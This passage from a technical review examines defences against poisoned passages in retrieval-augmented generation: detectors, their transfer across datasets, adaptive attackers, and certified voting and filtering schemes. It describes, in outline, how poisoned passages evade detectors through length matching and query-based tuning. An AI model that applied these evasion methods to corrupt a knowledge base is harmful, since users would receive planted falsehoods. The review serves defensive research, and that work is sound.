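Poisoned passages score so far below these averages that a threshold set on another dataset would probably still catch most of them. But HotpotQA's threshold is about twice MS MARCO's and would remove more clean passages from MS MARCO. GMTP already worsened retrieval on MS MARCO with the threshold set for that dataset, and Kim and colleagues do not report how much retrieval worsens with a threshold from another one.

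Jin and colleagues also recalculated CleanBase's threshold for each knowledge base, using the same rule and no labelled poison. CleanBase's embedding model can differ from the retriever's, so an operator can replace the retriever without refitting the detector. But in one of their tests, replacing only the embedding model let most of the poison through.

There is less evidence that the trained classifiers carry over. Ren and colleagues trained and tested D-SCAN on separate questions from the same datasets. Every attacked case used PoisonedRAG, with two of five passages poisoned. They did not test the classifier on any dataset, attack, retriever, generator or share of poisoned passages that was missing from its training.

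RevPRAG also achieved its high detection rates when trained and tested on examples from the same three datasets, and it did much worse in Ren and colleagues' comparison. There, ReDeEP, which was built to detect answers that the retrieved text does not support, had AUROC scores of 0.77 to 0.84 and beat RevPRAG on every dataset.

Edemacu and colleagues came closest to testing FilterRAG and ML-FilterRAG on a new attack when they switched from black-box to white-box PoisonedRAG. On MS MARCO, more poisoned text remained after filtering with the white-box version. For CEG-RAG, Moradi and colleagues mainly report detection rates on three familiar datasets, which do not measure transfer to a new one.

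### A scorer that seemed to carry over

Kumar and Sahaym ran the clearest test on an unseen dataset, using their own scorer. They trained it on poisoned passages for HotpotQA and MS MARCO, then ran it on PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions. Even with the question prefix deleted, it had an AUROC of 0.990. At its own threshold, it missed 11.8% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean ones.

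This looks like strong evidence of transfer, because neither the questions nor the passages had appeared in training. But Kumar and Sahaym attribute the result to length. PoisonedRAG's passages are short in all three datasets:

| Dataset | Median words, poisoned passage with question | Median words, clean passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36 | 81 |
| HotpotQA | 42 | 79 |
| MS MARCO | 32 | 52 |

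A scorer that learned to flag short passages on two of these datasets would also do well on the third, because the same attack produced short passages in all three. Its success would not show that it could recognise false information.

To test this, Kumar and Sahaym took genuine passages, changed only the fact under attack and matched their length to ordinary clean text. The scorer's AUROC on Natural Questions fell to 0.518, about the same as guessing, and its miss rate rose to 94.8%. The retriever still found 86.2% of the edited passages, so most of the poison could still reach the generator.

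Length is probably not the whole explanation. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.806 on the passages without the prefix, well below the scorer's 0.990. The scorer also used word choice, embeddings and comparisons between the retrieved passages, any of which could have picked up other patterns common to PoisonedRAG's texts. The edits changed both length and style, so the fall doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does show that nothing the scorer had learned still worked once the attacker wrote differently.

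A stronger test would therefore change both the dataset and the way the poison is written, because reusing the attack's template leaves the easiest clues in place for the detector.

### Generators used in the tests

Replacing the generator affects some detectors much more than others. GMTP and CleanBase filter passages before the generator runs, so a new generator cannot change which passages they remove, although it can change how much damage the poisoned passages they miss will do. D-SCAN, RevPRAG and ZKIP measure the generator's behaviour, so they need new tests for each generator.

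| Defence | Generators in its developers' tests | Does detection use the generator? |
|---|---|---|
| GMTP | Llama 2 7B | No |
| FilterRAG and ML-FilterRAG | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, among others | No, a separate small model |
| RAGDefender | Six, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o | No |
| TrustRAG | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and GPT-4o | In the second stage |
| ZKIP | GPT-4o mini | Yes |
| D-SCAN | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
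| RevPRAG | Five, with up to 13 billion parameters | Yes |

All the generators named in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues compared how ten somewhat newer ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, responded to attacks, but the comparison included no defences. All ten were vulnerable, though Claude was the most resistant, especially to attacks that aimed for a false answer. Only one generator in this field, Qwen3.5 4B, probably dates from 2026. Chen, Li and colleagues trained it to resist contaminated search results but did not test a detector with it.

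A better model also helps the attacker. With GPT-4o mini answering the questions, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items when GPT-4o mini also wrote the false passages, and on 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them. The retriever found slightly fewer of GPT-4.1's passages, so the increase came from the generator giving the false answer more often when it received them. Across four generators, GPT-4.1's passages succeeded 81% to 84% of the time, so the choice of model to write the passages mattered more here than the choice of model to answer the questions. These runs used no defence, so they don't show whether GPT-4.1's passages are also harder to detect.

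## What can be promised against an attacker who knows the defence?

A real attacker can read the published method, run the code and keep trying until an attack succeeds, so testing a detector on a new attack does not show how it performs against an attacker who targets it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a common mistake in which researchers attack their own defence and report the result as its robustness. The success rate they measure is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, because a better attack may exist. Stronger attacks have later overturned many such claims in AI security.

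Kumar and Sahaym tested their own scorer against one adaptive attacker on Natural Questions. The scorer missed 3.0% of the ordinary poisoned passages but 97.7% of the passages the attacker had tuned. The attacker learned only whether the scorer let each passage through, and used at most 500 queries per passage.

They then ran the other detectors on the same passages. Miss rates ranged from 6.9% to 100%, and the detector with the lowest rate also removed almost every clean passage. Even these rates are lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because nobody had tuned the passages to those detectors.

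### The argument that detection must fail

There is a general argument that no improvement in detectors will solve this problem:

1. A detector decides from properties it can measure, such as a passage's wording, its vector, and its similarity to the question and to other passages.
2. None of these properties depends on whether the passage is true.
3. For many false claims, there is therefore a fluent passage that matches honest text in every measured property.
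4. An attacker who controls the text and knows the detector can find such a passage.

If all four hold, the detector can do no better than chance. Let $r$ be the share of poisoned passages it catches and $f$ its false-positive rate. For any rule and any threshold,

$$r-f\leq \text{TV}(C,P)$$

where $C$ and $P$ are the distributions of the measured properties for clean and poisoned passages. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of measurements. If the distributions match, TV is 0, and a detector that flags 5% of clean passages catches at most 5% of the poison. If TV is 0.10, it catches at most 15%.

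The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a detector that checks a trustworthy outside source, or a model that learned the answer in training, does use information about truth. Without such help, a false passage from a legitimate source is very hard to catch, and Kumar and Sahaym exclude that case from their threat model.

*RAGSentinel* disputes the second premise in another way, arguing that a false claim leaves a trace in an encoder's internal values that rewriting the text cannot erase. However, its theorem assumes that this trace separates poisoned passages from clean ones, and the paper concedes in a remark beside the theorem that this will not hold for every false passage.

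The fourth premise is a question of cost, and evasion can make a passage harder to retrieve. Removing both the copied question and the length difference had that effect on Kumar and Sahaym's medical texts, but the retriever still found 69% of the edited passages on financial texts and 50% on legal texts. Their strongest edits avoided most of this cost:

| Knowledge base | Poisoned passages retrieved | Retrieved poison the scorer missed | Inserted poison that passed both |
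|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 86.2% | 94.8% | 82% |
| Medical | 95.8% | 100% | 96% |
| Legal | 75.7% | 49.7% | 38% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The medical result shows that a passage can evade the scorer and still rank highly, so an operator cannot count on evasion to lower a passage's rank.

Making poisoned passages resemble honest ones may even help the attacker. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) found that poisoned passages did more damage when their embeddings were closer to those of the honest passages.

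An attacker who knows the defence must still influence the answer for the attack to work. Detectors such as ZKIP measure that influence, but they can mistake an honest passage that the answer depends on for a poisoned one. A defence that limits how much any one passage can affect the answer does not need to tell the two apart.

### A vote among passages

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the generator answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, in isolation, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

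The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the Marlow Street Bridge. Seven lead to the correct year, 1931, two lead to 1958, and one gives no answer. In the worst case, the attacker replaces passages that support 1931 with passages that support 1958, and each replacement shrinks the lead by two votes.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 1931 | Votes for 1958 | Winner |
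|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1931 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1931 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1931 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1958 |

In general, if the correct answer has $a$ votes and its strongest rival has $b$, the correct answer still wins after $r$ replacements whenever

$$a-r>b+r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Here the limit is 2.5, so the system can tolerate two poisoned passages. This holds whatever the attacker writes or knows, because each passage counts as only one vote.

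Free text makes voting harder, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords and has the generator write a final answer from the rest, without seeing the passages. The other version combines the generator's next-token probabilities across the groups. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far one group can shift the total.

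For each question, Xiang and colleagues compute a lower bound on answer quality that holds for any set of poisoned passages up to a given number. They call the share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer the certifiable accuracy. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certifiable accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack but had no guaranteed correct answers. The 33-point gap between RobustRAG's two figures represents questions that it answered correctly without an attack but might get wrong under one.

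Their experiments mostly assume one poisoned passage among ten, and they point out that a guarantee is possible only if useful honest passages outnumber poisoned ones. Most of the original Natural Questions items in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had only one useful passage. If the other passages give no answer, the correct answer gets only one vote, and a single poisoned passage can replace the useful one or tie the vote.

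*RAGPart & RAGMask* similarly objects that RobustRAG needs many passages that each answer the question alone, plus a separate model call for each one. Questions that require facts from two passages are a particular problem because RobustRAG processes each passage separately.

### A graph of contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that reducing answers to keywords or probabilities loses too much information. Their defence uses separate answers only to choose passages, and then gives the generator the chosen passages in full:

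1. The generator answers the question from each passage separately.
2. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
3. The program builds a graph with one point per passage and links any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no links between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
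5. The generator answers from that set.

In the bridge example, the passage with no answer contradicts neither date, so the set supporting 1931 has eight passages and the set supporting 1958 has three. After two replacements, the worst case is six against five, and the program still picks 1931.

If the contradiction model never makes a mistake and fewer than half the passages are poisoned, the chosen set is exactly the set of honest passages. Shen and colleagues' main theorem allows some mistakes but assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned. Let $m$ be the number of honest passages, $\epsilon_1$ the chance of a false contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance of missing a contradiction between an honest answer and a poisoned one. The theorem requires

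$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant below one half, $\delta$ is a small positive constant and $e$ is about 2.718. The chance that a poisoned passage enters the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages grows.

If two of ten passages are poisoned and $\mu$ is 0.4, $\epsilon_1$ must be below 5% and $\epsilon_2$ below about 17%. If 20 of 100 are poisoned, $\epsilon_1$ must be below 0.5%. Retrieving more passages strengthens the guarantee but requires a much more accurate contradiction model. The model Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures do not measure $\epsilon_1$ or $\epsilon_2$ directly, but they give little reason to expect errors below 0.5%. The theorem also applies only when the number of passages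 is "large enough", so it gives no specific guarantee for ten.

Honest passages can break the assumptions too. Honest sources may disagree, as in the bridge example, and a passage that does not address the question cannot contradict a false answer. Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a particular answer must depart from what the honest passages say. This makes sense if most of those passages answer the question.

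Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of this filter, which used a small open model to detect contradictions, on PoisonedRAG's original Natural Questions passages. It missed 93.5% of the poison and removed 45.8% of the clean passages. About half of the ten candidates were poisoned, so the result does not contradict the theorem, which covers poisoning of up to a fifth of the candidates. It shows how badly this approach can fail above that limit, where the largest consistent set of passages may be the attacker's.

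### Consensus inside an encoder

RAGSentinel also looks for a majority, but it compares the effects of passages on an encoder instead of comparing answers. A separate encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage. The difference between the two internal states is that passage's shift. RAGSentinel limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which removes what all the passages have in common. It then finds the geometric median of the resulting vectors, called residuals, and favours passages that lie close to this median and to their nearest neighbours. It sends at most half of the retrieved passages to the generator.

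The geometric median of a set of points is the location with the smallest total distance to them. If six values are 0 and four are 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0. A minority can shift the mean a long way but has much less effect on the median.

*RAGSentinel* proves that the generator receives only honest passages if fewer than half the passages are poisoned, the honest residuals cluster together, and the poisoned residuals lie far enough from them. The last two conditions are much stricter than they sound. Subtracting the average makes all the residuals sum to zero, so with one poisoned passage among ten, the centre of the nine honest residuals is a ninth as far from zero as the poisoned residual. The theorem requires that centre's distance from zero to exceed 1.25 times the largest gap between any two honest residuals, so the poisoned residual must be more than 11 times as long as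 that gap.

Real passages are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. In one worked example in the paper, about withdrawing money from a retirement account, two honest passages score as more suspicious than one of the two poisoned passages, which the conditions rule out. The filter still removed both poisoned passages, so it can work where the proof does not apply. The scores in these examples warrant some caution, because several are above 2, the highest value the published formula allows.

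The experiments also show that an honest majority is not enough. These averages cover three datasets, with ten retrieved passages:

| Poisoned passages | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |

*RAGSentinel* includes three adaptive attacks, each using one poisoned passage and targeting a different part of the filter. With Mistral 7B as the generator, the largest increase in attack success was from 5% to 11%, on MS MARCO. The same attacks succeeded 3% or 4% of the time against RobustRAG on that dataset, but they were not designed to defeat it.

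The defence assumes that the attacker cannot access its encoder, and the adaptive attackers supposedly did not know which one it used. But they used BGE-M3, which is also the defence's default, so the test may have been harder for the defence than the stated assumptions suggest. However, the attackers never targeted all the parts of the filter at once, and they chose from only 50 candidate passages per question, so a larger search could do better.

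### Limiting influence without a guarantee

RAGPart, the other method in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, limits the influence of words within a passage. It splits each passage into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors in different combinations. It then ranks passages once for each combination and keeps those that appear most often among the top results.

Suppose a passage has three fragments whose dot products with the question are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, and the third is poisoned. Averaging them in pairs gives scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50, so no pair scores as high as the poisoned fragment alone. If RAGPart joined the text of each pair before embedding it, the poisoned words could still dominate two of the three embeddings.

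RAGPart builds on a method with a proven guarantee, which holds only if fewer than about half the fragments are poisoned. *RAGPart & RAGMask* acknowledges that the proof no longer applies when the system retrieves several passages, because a poisoned passage can collect enough votes without ranking first. Retrieving only one passage would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful. Like RAGMask, RAGPart offers little protection against passages that are relevant but false, because every fragment of such a passage helps it rank highly.

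Dekel and colleagues limit the influence of retrieved passages inside the generator. In a standard language model, the words of one passage can affect how the model represents the words of later passages. Their method, SDAG, prevents this by changing the attention mask, which determines the words the model can use at each point. The question and the answer still draw on all the passages.

This design does not limit how much one persuasive passage can influence the answer, so it has no guarantee like RobustRAG's. But it suits the single-passage attacks that clustering misses. Dekel and colleagues tested three open models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SDAG consistently beat RAGDefender when one retrieved passage was poisoned. When several were poisoned, combining SDAG with an existing defence worked best.

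| Defence | What the proof promises | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A minimum answer quality, calculated for each question | A known maximum number of poisoned passages; enough honest passages that support the answer |
| ReliabilityRAG | A high probability that no poisoned passage reaches the generator | At most a fifth poisoned; a very accurate contradiction model; many passages |
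| RAGSentinel | Only honest passages reach the generator | Fewer than half poisoned; tightly clustered honest residuals; distant poisoned ones |
| RAGPart | Nothing, if the system retrieves several passages | |
| SDAG | Nothing | |

RobustRAG's guarantee is the most useful of the three because its main assumption is a number. The other two proofs also depend on how a contradiction model or an encoder responds to the attacker's text.

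### Accuracy and computing time

*RAGSentinel* also compares its defence with RobustRAG and an undefended system. The figures below are averages over three generators. The attack success rates are for one PoisonedRAG passage among ten.

| | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack, Natural Questions | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Correct without an attack, HotpotQA | 73% | 56% | 66% |
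| Correct without an attack, MS MARCO | 82% | 81% | 76% |
| Attack success, Natural Questions | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Attack success, HotpotQA | 57% | 29% | 9% |
| Attack success, MS MARCO | 33% | 7% | 6% |

RobustRAG loses the most accuracy on HotpotQA, as expected for questions that need several passages. RAGSentinel loses less there, but it always discards half the passages. Its reported false-positive rates of 1% to 6% exclude honest passages that pass the filter but are then dropped so that only half remain.

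On Natural Questions, an answer took 0.49 seconds without a defence, 0.99 seconds with RAGSentinel and 3.15 seconds with RobustRAG. For ten passages, ReliabilityRAG needs ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer. It also checks up to 1,024 sets of passages in milliseconds. With 20 passages there are about a million sets, and for larger numbers Shen and colleagues switch to random samples that favour reliable passages. Kumar and Sahaym's version of the contradiction filter took 7.3 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, and TrustRAG's clustering stage took 0.1 seconds.

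RAGPart shifts much of its overhead to storage. If it splits each passage into five fragments and combines them in threes, it stores ten vectors per passage instead of one. SDAG adds no model calls, but operators can use it only with models whose attention mask they control. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, though Dekel and colleagues recovered the loss with brief fine-tuning.

### Who limits the number of poisoned passages?

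None of these guarantees holds if every retrieved passage is poisoned. Suppose all ten passages say a bridge opened in 1958. They could all be honest, or they could all be forged and the bridge could have opened in 1931. A system that answers only from the passages must respond the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises if five passages say 1931 and five say 1958. The model's stored knowledge could settle which date is right, but Xiang and colleagues assume this knowledge is missing or unreliable, since otherwise the system would not need retrieval.

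PoisonedRAG's five passages often take all five places in the retrieved results. To make a vote safe, an earlier stage would have to limit the number of poisoned passages that reach it, whatever the attacker writes.

Adversarial training has not provided such a limit, because most long attack searches still succeeded against the hardened retriever, and a relevant false passage may need no edits to be retrieved.

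Detectors do not provide a guarantee either, because a measured miss rate applies only to the attacks tested. Suppose a detector misses 5% of poisoned passages, an attacker inserts five, and the misses are independent. Three or more would get through about 0.1% of the time, so the vote in the bridge example would be fairly safe. If the attacker adapts and 97.7% of passages get through, all five will get through about 89% of the time.

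A detector can also weaken the vote by removing honest passages. If it removes two of the seven that support 1931, the count falls to five against two, and the system can tolerate only one poisoned passage instead of two. An attacker who knows the detector might try to cause such removals.

None of the experiments on trained retrievers or detectors proves a limit on how many poisoned passages an adaptive attacker can get through. For now, the limit has to come from control over who can write to the knowledge base. Shen and colleagues assume that it is hard to place many pages near the top of a major search engine's results, which is reasonable in practice but unproven. A company could instead give each verified source one vote, so an attacker with one account would have one vote however many passages they inserted. That protection would depend on how hard it is to open or take over more accounts.
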